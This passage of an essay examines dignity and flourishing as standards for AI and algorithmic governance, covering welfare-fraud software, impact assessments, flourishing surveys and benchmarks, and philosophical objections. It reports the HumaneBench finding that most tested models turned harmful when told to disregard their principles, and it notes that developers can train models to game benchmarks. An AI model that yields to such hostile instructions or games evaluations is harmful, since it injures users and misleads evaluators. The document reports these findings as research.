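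All three depend on people who know how to use them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* draws on interviews with organisations that make or use high-risk AI and finds that many don't know how to assess the risks to rights systematically. BioDiritto, summarising the same research, adds that current assessments concentrate on data protection, technical matters and discrimination. Dignity is easy to leave out because no department is responsible for it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is meant to help organisations make these assessments and sets out a five-phase procedure, mainly for public authorities.

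### Whether assessments stop anything

In 2021, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* noted that there was little evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessments would work or were even desirable. The evidence since then comes mostly from individual cases, and the most instructive involves a real system for detecting welfare fraud.

Amsterdam developed software called Smart Check to screen applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the software used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city had followed the recommended practices and spent heavily on them. After its tests showed bias, the city revised the software and tried it on live applications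 from April to July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

The assessment succeeded, though it was expensive. A questionnaire would not have been enough, because officials who filled one in before the pilot could have sincerely written that they had found and corrected the bias. They learned otherwise only by counting what the software did to real applicants, and they had said in advance that they would use the pilot to decide whether the software was better for citizens.

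Elsewhere, outside pressure seems to matter more. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a case study from San José, California, concludes that assessments can't halt a deployment by themselves, and that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to concerns residents have put on record. City staff still found assessments useful, because talking to community groups at the start can prevent a backlash later. In the Netherlands, a court stopped SyRI, a national system for predicting welfare fraud, in 2020 because it violated the right to private life.

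Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) lists 61 occasions on which governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused automated systems. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) counts a decision not to build a system as a way of abandoning it, but a project that an official drops after the zero questions rarely makes the news, so such lists probably underrate assessments. The Dutch government has tested its own rights assessment in 16 pilot projects, which the OECD describes as a way to build expertise. The Government of the Netherlands' report on the pilots (2024) recommended that public bodies share their assessments when they use the same algorithm. Sharing would save money and let one town learn of a fault that another had already found.

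### Asking people how they are living

These assessments mainly test for harm, so a system can pass all of them and still benefit no one. In paragraph 159 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV calls for measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. If the city hires 50 fraud investigators, their salaries add to GDP whether or not anyone's life improves.

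The best-known alternative for individuals comes from Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard. In 2017 he proposed a short questionnaire with two questions on each of five domains:

- happiness and satisfaction with life;
- mental and physical health;
- meaning and purpose;
- character and virtue;
- close social relationships.

People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10. Two more questions, one about worries over living expenses and one about worries over safety, food or housing, assess whether people have the means to keep flourishing. The list draws on more than one theory of the good life, since a purely hedonist measure would cover only happiness. But all the answers are self-reported, which is a particular problem for assessing character. One question asks people how far they always act to promote good, and a good but modest person may give herself a lower score than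 a conceited person who mistreats others.

VanderWeele and his colleagues used these questions in the Global Flourishing Study, which follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories through yearly interviews. In the first results, published in April 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. Several middle-income countries did better than richer ones on meaning and relationships, though not on financial security. In many countries, young adults were doing no better than middle-aged people and worse than older people. People who attended religious services every week tended to report higher flourishing.

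These findings support Leo's view that income is a poor guide to how well people live, but they don't show that poverty is good for anyone or that going to church causes flourishing. Healthy, sociable people may find it easier to attend. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because a Japanese respondent who thinks it immodest to answer "10" may be living as well as an Indonesian who doesn't. As the study continues, it will track changes in the same people over time, which are more informative.

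In 2020 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard for applying such measures to AI. The standard, IEEE 7010, recommends that developers identify whom a system affects, choose indicators of well-being, collect data on them, use the results to improve the system, and repeat the process. The indicators come from 12 domains, including health, work, community, government and life satisfaction. For the welfare software, the city would record claimants' health, rent arrears and trust in officials before and after it introduced the system, as well as the money it recovered from fraud. IEEE 7010 has no pass mark, so if claimants' health got worse, the city would still have to decide what to do.

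### Testing AI models for flourishing

Surveys take years, but developers release new models every few months. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions they can put to any model in a day.

Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious groups, released the Flourishing AI Benchmark in July 2025. It has 1,229 questions, some with a correct answer and some open-ended, and it scores models on VanderWeele's six domains plus a seventh, faith and spirituality. Other AI models grade each answer, including on domains beyond its main subject, so advice about money can lose marks for its effect on a marriage. The best of the first 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably well in every domain. The models were weakest on faith, character and meaning.

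Gloo combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. Uneven scores therefore produce a lower total than they would with an ordinary average. For example, a model with six scores of 80 and one of 20 has an ordinary average of 71 but a geometric mean of 66. A low score reduces the total but disqualifies the model only if it is zero.

HumaneBench, released in November 2025 by a group called Building Humane Technology, tests how easily a model can be made to stop behaving well. It has 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and scores the answers from −1 to +1 on eight principles, including respect for the user's attention, dignity and long-term well-being. The group tested about 15 popular models with their normal settings, with an instruction to put these principles first, and with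 an instruction to disregard them. Every model improved when told to prioritise the principles, but about two thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard them. The harmful result matters most in practice, because a company that builds an app on someone else's model writes its own instructions, which its users never see.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both sets of results, so the scores are a better guide to what the tests can detect than to how today's AI behaves.

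The largest developers have also published norms for how their models should treat users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Since October 2025, OpenAI has asked its assistant, through its Model Spec, to support people's ties to others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

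Both norms address the concern about companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. They are still statements of intent, from companies that usually earn more when people use their products more. To check whether the companies follow them, outsiders would need data on how users are doing after a year, and the companies hold most of it.

### What a good score can hide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people, yet a group making up so small a share would barely change an average taken over all users.

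Averages can also hide a deliberate wrong. Suppose the city's fraud software saves money, and the city spends it on parks. This raises flourishing by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale for each of the 498,400 residents who were not wrongly flagged, a total gain of 9,968 points. The 1,600 honest people who lost their income each drop by 5 points, a total loss of 8,000, so the city's average still rises. A mayor who judged the software by that average would have to call it a success and might reasonably want to expand it.

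Looking at each person's score separately doesn't solve the problem either. A woman whom the city falsely accuses of fraud may still report a higher score than the lonely official who accused her, because she has a loving family, good health and a strong sense of purpose. The city has wronged her, but her score doesn't show this because it measures how her life is going, not how the city treated her.

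Scores also give people a reason to improve the score itself rather than what it measures. Canada's federal departments complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions. Each answer earns points, and more points mean a higher risk level with stricter requirements (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The government's rules also take 15 per cent off the total if a department has enough safeguards. A system that scores 55 per cent then drops to about 47, which moves it from the third of four risk levels to the second, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The safeguards may be worth having, but the deduction allows departments to use good records and a consultation with lawyers in place of a person who will listen to the claimant, and they aren't an adequate replacement.

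Developers of AI models face a similar temptation, since they can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark until it learns to give answers that the judges score highly. The judges may also be biased. HumaneBench had people check some answers by hand and used one AI model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to grade the rest. The few models that kept their scores under hostile instructions came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can favour text they have written themselves, so although these models may well have behaved best, it would be reassuring to see a large panel of people reach the same verdict.

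The deepest problem with benchmarks is that they grade answers one at a time, while AI affects people's flourishing over many exchanges. Xu and colleagues point out that the same sympathetic reply may console one user, trap another in dependence and strengthen a third's delusion. Harm builds up over a relationship, as someone learns from hundreds of small reassurances that disagreement is unkind, even though each reply could earn full marks. Xu and colleagues add that cooler wording doesn't help much, because a system that briskly offers "some options" can do the same damage if it is available without limit.

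In Kirk's trial, too, the more engaging chatbots did not improve people's emotional health. A fairer test of a model would randomly assign some people to use it and others not to, then ask all of them VanderWeele's questions several months later. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Benchmarks are therefore useful for catching bad answers quickly, but they can't show whether the people using a model are flourishing.

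### Prohibiting first and weighing afterwards

In the mayor's average, many small benefits can outweigh a serious wrong. Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem. If the city counts each wrongly flagged person's loss ten times over, ten times as many parks will bring the total back in favour of the software. Any score that adds up gains and losses puts some price on stopping a woman's income without giving her a hearing, but under Kant's distinction between price and dignity, there is no such price.

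Some schemes avoid this by splitting the decision into two stages. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes first excluding every use of AI that fails a minimum standard of rights, then comparing the remaining options on performance, cost and other criteria. Good results in the second stage can't make up for a failure in the first. For example, if the city's minimum standard is that nobody loses an income without a chance to answer, it would exclude any way of looking for fraud that denies people that chance.

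| Option | Hearing before payments stop? | Net money recovered in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flag claims and stop payments at once | No | €2 million |
| Flag claims, keep paying and hear the claimant | Yes | €1.6 million |
| Check 2,000 claims at random, with a hearing | Yes | €0.2 million |

An official who looks only at the money chooses the first option. The two-stage rule excludes that option before the comparison, so the second is chosen. The hearings cost the city €400,000, or €200 for each person flagged. If tests then showed that the software targets single mothers without good reason, and the city also had a rule against discrimination, the second option would be excluded too. The city would then choose random checks, though they recover very little.

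The EU AI Act has the same structure, with its outright bans as the first stage. So does Anthropic's constitution, which treats a few prohibitions as absolute limits on what Claude may do rather than considerations to weigh. But those prohibitions cover extreme acts, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. A user's long-term well-being belongs to the second stage, where the model has to balance it against the user's wishes and freedom to run their own life. HUDERIA includes both kinds of test, one for whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and one for whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights, but it doesn't specify which comes first. The order matters in practice because officials who have already calculated that a system will bring in €2 million a year are likely to be more reluctant to veto it.

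Ahn also applies the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using an analogy from Genesis, where Adam may eat from every tree in the garden except one. In Ahn's design, an independent monitor would check each consequential action against boundaries that people had set beforehand, and block any action outside them until a responsible person allowed the system to resume. Ahn has not built or tested this design.

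Two-stage schemes have trouble with probability. Even in the second option, a letter will sometimes get lost and someone's payments will stop before she has had a hearing. If the first stage excluded every system that might violate a right, it would exclude all of them, and human caseworkers as well. The first stage works better as a test of what a procedure is designed to do, leaving accidents to the ratings of scale and probability. But a city could promise hearings and then hire so few staff that a third of them never take place. At some point a foreseeable failure has to count as part of the design, and to set that point the city must weigh the cost of more staff against the chance of wronging someone.

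The scheme also assumes that at least one option passes. In many cities the current system would fail, because caseworkers already stop payments on suspicion and explain why later. Rejecting the software then leaves claimants with a practice that violates the same rule. The city has to change that practice, and while it does so, it must compare two wrong ways of treating people.

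## The objection that dignity and flourishing are too vague to guide decisions

The word "dignity" gives city officials little help when they have to choose between two wrong ways of treating people. Some critics think it never helps anyone. They argue that dignity adds nothing to respect for people's choices, that judges can use it to support either side, that developers read about it without changing what they do, and that companies use it to deflect criticism. Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the others.

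### Whether dignity is anything more than autonomy

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial called "Dignity Is a Useless Concept". A chapter in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* distinguishes two complaints in it. At worst, Macklin thought, people use "dignity" as a slogan in place of an argument. In other cases the word is merely redundant. For example, a patient who asks to die with dignity wants to decide about her own treatment, and respect for autonomy already covers that wish. Macklin concluded that medical ethics could drop the word "without any loss of content".

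The Council, which advised President George W. Bush, published its collection in 2008, partly to answer Macklin. Steven Pinker reviewed it in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, published in The New Republic, and sided with Macklin. He pointed out that ideas of dignity vary with time and place, and that despots have used dignity to justify repression. He also thought people often give up dignity for other benefits, as when they have a colonoscopy.

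Most of Pinker's examples concern composure or status. A man in a hospital gown that opens at the back has lost some composure, but no defender of ontological dignity thinks he has lost any of that dignity. Pinker comes close to their view when he writes that what ultimately matters is respect for the person, not the outward signs that usually prompt it. He could reply that "respect for the person" is then a clearer phrase than "dignity." So the dispute is about whether respecting people means anything more than respecting their choices.

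Patients who can't make choices are the obvious test of whether dignity adds anything to autonomy. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, examines the cases of Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three infants with devastating brain damage. Medical experts testified that the infants couldn't see, hear or respond meaningfully, and probably felt no pain. British courts let doctors withdraw life support, partly because continuing it would offend the infants' dignity. Autonomy can't explain what anyone owed these infants, because they had no autonomy.

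Yet Ryan also finds that the usual accounts of dignity didn't support the rulings. If dignity comes from reason, the infants lacked it, and if it comes from being human or being loved, keeping them alive arguably respected it. Her solution draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving the morally important facts about someone their proper weight and acting accordingly. For a patient, those facts include vulnerability to harm, the chance of benefit and the parents' wishes.

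Recognition respect doesn't determine which facts are important. Ryan considers this flexibility a strength and takes the facts from established medical practice. But a judge could weigh the same facts without using the word "dignity". Macklin was therefore wrong to think that autonomy covers everything, though she has a point that the word "dignity" contributed little in those courtrooms.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if dignity meant only autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself be an affront to dignity. A defender of autonomy can answer that both destroy people's power to choose. That is a good answer, but it stretches "autonomy" to cover food, shelter and protection from one's own contracts, and the word then needs as much explaining as "dignity" does. According to Commonweal's summary, the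 theologian Paul Griffiths similarly replied to Pinker that autonomy is no more straightforward an idea than dignity.

The argument for replacing dignity with something more precise would also count against rights, which Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx thought people could do without. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of 15 years of replies to Macklin, describes dignity as a generic concept. "Injury" is generic too, and the word is still useful even though a surgeon needs to know whether the patient has a burn or a broken leg.

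People dispute the meaning of flourishing at least as much as that of dignity, yet Pinker relies on it when he accuses the Council of not wanting medicine to "maximize health and flourishing". His demand for evidence is more convincing. If the state wants to ban something that adults freely choose, such as dwarf-tossing, because it might make onlookers callous, he thinks the state should have to show that this happens. France's Council of State had no such evidence when it ruled against Manuel Wackenheim.

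### Courts on both sides

In *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, the legal scholar McCrudden (2008) found that judges agree on a minimum core of meaning, which is that every human being has intrinsic worth, that others must respect it, and that the state exists for the sake of individuals and not the reverse. Beyond this core, he found little common understanding of what dignity requires, either between countries or within them. He thinks judges and the lawyers who appear before them like the word partly because it gives judges more discretion.

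Abortion shows what he means. Germany's Constitutional Court invoked dignity in 1975 against a woman's right to end a pregnancy, and the US Supreme Court invoked it in 1992 to protect that right. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds a similar division in England and France, between dignity as respect for humanity and dignity as respect for autonomy. A campaigner for assisted dying and her opponent can therefore both use the word correctly without addressing each other's arguments.

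The complaint that dignity is too vague predates the case law on it. McCrudden quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, who in 1837 called human dignity "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists".

Court records, however, make the disagreement look wider than it is. Few governments argue in court that slavery is compatible with dignity, so judges mostly see cases on which reasonable people differ. A study of appeals over the word "negligence" would also make it look hopelessly unclear, though most drivers know that reading while driving is negligent. But new technology tends to produce the kind of case that people take to court, so McCrudden's finding is still a serious problem for anyone who expects dignity to settle disputes about AI.

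### Eighteen centuries to condemn slavery

Leo XIV himself gives a strong example of how the idea of dignity can fail to settle a moral question. In paragraph 176 of *Magnifica humanitas*, he writes that the Church had continuously affirmed the dignity of every human being, but that it took "eighteen centuries for its full incompatibility with slavery to be explicitly recognized".

In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual servitude. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that nobody should enslave the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Both popes believed that God made human beings in his own image. The Irish Examiner's *Pope makes historic apology for Holy See's own role in legitimising slavery* reports that Church institutions had also owned slaves, and that Leo XIV regards Leo XIII's 1888 condemnation of slavery as the first explicit one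 by a pope.

Others had condemned slavery as a violation of human dignity before Leo XIII did. McCrudden quotes Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence and called slavery a "shameless violation of human dignity". In 1848, 40 years before Leo's condemnation, the new French Republic abolished slavery as an affront to human dignity.

To argue from dignity against slavery, Bolívar needed the premise that owning a man is incompatible with his worth, however kindly the owner treats him. He did not need a new definition of dignity. Many theologians had denied the premise, teaching that master and slave had equal souls but different stations in life, and that the victors in a just war could enslave their captives. The premise now seems too obvious to state, so it is easy to forget that the argument from dignity once depended on it.

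Leo says that people can't judge the morality of those decisions by today's standards, but he also refuses to play down the delay. This excuse is stronger for the ancient world than for the popes of Bolívar's lifetime, who could have read the abolitionists. Many of the people who failed to see the premise also had money or power at stake. Institutions therefore have a reason not to let those who profit from a practice decide whether it respects dignity, and this applies to software companies as much as to slave owners.

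The admission is awkward for the Church too. A writer in Commonweal notes that Leo calls the change a development of doctrine, and that the word "development" can provoke argument because teachings that now seem settled might one day change. A Catholic can be certain that patients have dignity and still be cautious about her own judgment of what it requires of a new machine.

### Principles that change nothing

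Even if people agreed on what dignity requires, their agreement might have no effect on the engineers who build AI systems. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and dignity in only 13. Jobin's team noted that the guidelines left dignity undefined, except to specify that it belongs to humans and not to robots.

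The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in the same year that such principles can't guarantee ethical AI. He compared AI development with medicine, where general principles work fairly well. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition, know tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licences. Mostly none of this applies to AI developers, and their employers' interests may conflict with the public's. Luke Munn was harsher, calling the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless in "The Uselessness of AI Ethics" (2022).

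Both complaints apply to transparency and fairness as much as to dignity, so they don't show that dignity is a worse principle. Mittelstadt's comparison is also a partial defence of principles, because it implies that they can work in a profession with the right institutions.

In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code of ethics changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. That code asks members to contribute to human well-being. Those participants answered no differently from the control group.

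With only 168 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, and people lose nothing by choosing well in an imaginary dilemma. But in 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues ran a much larger test of a related claim, from an earlier study, that students cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments. They repeated that study in 25 laboratories with more than 5,000 participants and also found no effect.

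AI models seem to respond to general principles better than developers do. In 2023 Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single instruction, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, though more detailed rules gave finer control over particular harms. The HumaneBench results also support this, although instructions could make most of the models it tested harmful too. Both experiments measured only what models wrote in tests, but training a model on a general principle can still make a measurable difference.

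Precise rules can fail too. In 2009 researchers reported that the death rate after surgery had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that adopted a short checklist. But after the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, a study of 101 hospitals there found no significant drop in deaths. The most likely explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. So making a principle more precise only partly solves the problem. Someone also has to want it to work or face consequences if it doesn't.

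### Principles as cover

A company may sign a statement of principles because the statement has no effect. Critics call this ethics-washing. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to the work of an expert group he belonged to, which wrote AI guidelines for the European Commission. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines used only "critical concerns" but kept the references to dignity, to which nobody had objected.

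The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, made a similar charge about Anthropic's presence at the launch of *Magnifica humanitas*, where the company's co-founder Chris Olah spoke. A company that appears beside the pope can look ethical without changing its products. UnHerd uses a related term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, "criti-hype", for dire warnings about a technology that also advertise it.

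The Vatican has reasons for talking to such companies. UnHerd notes that Leo describes the Church's role as one of "listening and dialog" and appeals to the better instincts of coders, executives and investors. That would be hard to do if he refused to meet them. Olah welcomed the Church's contribution. A company under commercial pressure could benefit from a critic who "answers to neither shareholders nor states" (Su, 2026, *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*).

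Olah also used the occasion to say that AI models show "evidence of introspection", which is hard to reconcile with Leo's view that they have no experience. This looks more like disagreement than flattery, but it also gave his company's field remarkable publicity.

Both sides may have had good motives, but Gebru's concern would still be reasonable, because publicity helps a company whatever its motives. Outsiders can judge a company better by looking for promises it could be caught breaking. In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge. Journalists noticed at once because the pledge was specific. If Google had promised only to respect human dignity, it could have changed its weapons policy without dropping the promise.

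### How readers received Leo's letter

*Magnifica humanitas* drew some of the same complaints. *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (Cusack, 2026) reports that The New York Times found it "disappointingly mild", while Forbes read it as a warning of "moral, social collapse". Cusack sees the contrast as a sign of something profoundly Catholic, but a sceptic could conclude that the letter is vague enough to suit anybody. Cusack partly concedes this by observing that readers found in it whatever they already feared most.

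UnHerd called the letter bold and "extremely sensible" but complained that it is 40,000 words long, of which about 3,500 summarise earlier encyclicals. It also regretted that the letter lacked the anger of earlier popes, such as Pius XI, who in 1931 attacked a "despotic economic dictatorship".

InfoVaticana's *The thematic dispersion of Magnifica Humanitas* objects that a document about everything risks treating no subject fully. The subjects it lists include cryptocurrencies, teenagers' phones, nuclear deterrence and journalists who exposed abuse in the Church. The criticism is fair, but covering many subjects doesn't make a letter vague. Leo's rule that nobody may leave lethal decisions to machines is definite enough for an army to know whether it has broken it, though his call for a "shared discernment process" is too vague for that kind of check.

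Leo doesn't mention superintelligence or biological weapons that AI might help someone make, which disappointed readers who consider these the gravest dangers. Su reports a related criticism by the political writer Yuval Levin, who thinks Leo defines AI so narrowly and dismissively that he can't reckon with how much it may change the world. A pope writing for future generations has some reason to avoid forecasts, but Leo could have mentioned superintelligence without making one, since several companies openly aim to build it. His omission of biological weapons is harder to explain, because he could have condemned them in a sentence with hardly any argument.

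Defenders think these critics missed the letter's subject. Cusack considers an essay by René Tapia and Asanga Welikala the best of the early responses. They summed up the letter as "AI changes the structure of power". On their reading, Leo is asking who governs the systems people increasingly depend on, and that question matters however intelligent the systems become. The Guardian thought the secular world could support his message. In *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), the English professor John Plotz recalls thinking of Galileo and feeling dread when he heard that a pope was writing about AI. He came to admire Leo's case for regulation, though not his belief that human beings have a special place in nature.

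Su's own criticism bears more directly on vagueness. She thinks Leo needed to say more about what it means to be human than that it involves accepting imperfection. She also worries that people who let AI make their decisions may lose the judgment they need to evaluate it. If she is right, even a clear standard would become harder to apply as people relied more on AI.

### Specification

The best general reply to the charge of vagueness comes from the American philosopher Henry Richardson, who in 1990 described how people can narrow a principle until it fits a kind of case, a method he called specification. They add details about who must do what, to whom, when and by what means. The narrower rule must fit with everything else they believe on reflection, and anyone who follows it must still be following the original principle. Specification differs from deduction because the principle alone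 doesn't contain the answer, and from weighing principles by intuition because it requires stated reasons.

Xu and colleagues use this method for chatbots. They reason that respect for dignity forbids manipulating people's beliefs, even for their own good. They consider someone who tells a chatbot that his neighbours are plotting against him. A system designed to please him would agree, and he would take its agreement as evidence. So they require the chatbot to acknowledge what he is going through, but if it can't verify his belief, it must not elaborate on it and should invite him to check it. A tester could read a conversation and judge whether the chatbot complied. Pinker accepts something similar when he writes that dignity, once people specify it precisely, becomes a matter of ordinary thoughtfulness, such as giving patients better hospital gowns.

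Two honest officials might specify the same principle differently. One could decide that respecting housing applicants means giving them written reasons, and the other that it means addressing them by their surnames. They can test both rules on a case they already agree about. Under the second rule, the woman who fled a violent partner would get a courteous letter but still not know why the city had rejected her, so that rule doesn't address what was wrong. People can test interpretations of dignity in general against agreed cases such as slavery, torture and experiments on unwilling patients. These cases won't settle whether the city should have 14 days to reply or 21, but a council can simply choose a deadline.

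Lawyers handle other broad terms in the same way. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but nobody can tell from the word "vehicle" alone whether it excludes roller skates. Hart called this open texture and thought all general rules had some. Constitutional terms have a lot of it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated railway carriages were compatible with "the equal protection of the laws", and in 1954 it held that segregated schools were not. Few people see this change in interpretation as a reason to delete the clause.

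Alternatives to dignity, such as risk and welfare, also need defining. Comparisons of risk depend on the unit of measurement. In British figures for the 1990s, flying was about 60 times safer than driving per kilometre but about three times more dangerous per journey. An official who promotes welfare must decide whether to count pleasure, satisfied desires or something else.

"Fairness" has a mathematical difficulty as well. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants high-risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. The company replied that its scores were fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both could be right. The share of harmless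 people whom a system wrongly flags is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

where *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. Suppose *v* and *c* are 60 per cent for two groups. If half of one group reoffends, the system wrongly flags 40 per cent of its harmless members. If 30 per cent of the other group reoffends, the figure is 17 per cent. Unless the predictions are perfect, no system can make all three measures equal for groups that reoffend at different rates. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, and the word "fairness" doesn't settle it.

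This comparison shows that vagueness is no reason to single out dignity, but not that dignity is as easy to apply as the other standards. Once people choose a measure of fairness, a computer can check it routinely, whereas a person has to judge whether someone got a genuine hearing. Defining dignity more precisely also can't settle who has it, which is what people dispute when they disagree about embryos.

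### What the concepts decided in each case

In the table below, "alone" means that someone who accepts the concept and knows the facts needs no further moral premise.

| Case | Did dignity or flourishing decide it? | What else people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving men with syphilis untreated for research | Alone | Nothing |
| Torturing a man who beat his partner | Alone | Nothing |
| Making sexual images of a woman without her consent | Alone | Nothing to see the wrong, but lawmakers had to define the safeguards that companies owe |
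| Owning slaves | With an added premise | That owning people is incompatible with their worth, however kind the owner |
| Shooting down a hijacked aircraft | With added premises | That killing passengers to save others treats them as objects, and that a state answers more for those it kills than for those it fails to save |
| Letting weapons choose human targets | With added premises, which many people reject | That someone must deliberate about taking each life, and that launching the weapon isn't enough |
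| Explaining automated decisions | With added premises | That jobs, credit and homes matter greatly, and that whoever decides has power over the applicant |
| Stopping welfare payments without a hearing | With an added premise | That losing an income is serious enough to require a hearing first |
| AI companions that make users feel guilty for leaving | With an added premise | That people live worse when a product manipulates them into staying |
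| Other AI companions | Not at all | A particular theory of the good life, and evidence about who loses human company |
| A comfortable income without jobs | Not at all | A view on whether work is itself part of living well |
| A pill that ends grief | Not at all | A view on whether grief is part of living well |
| Throwing a willing man with dwarfism | Not at all | A view on who may judge a man's own dignity |
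| Ranking embryos | Not at all | A view on whether embryos have dignity |
| Slowing AI development in general | Not at all | Estimates of the danger, and of what people would do with the extra time |
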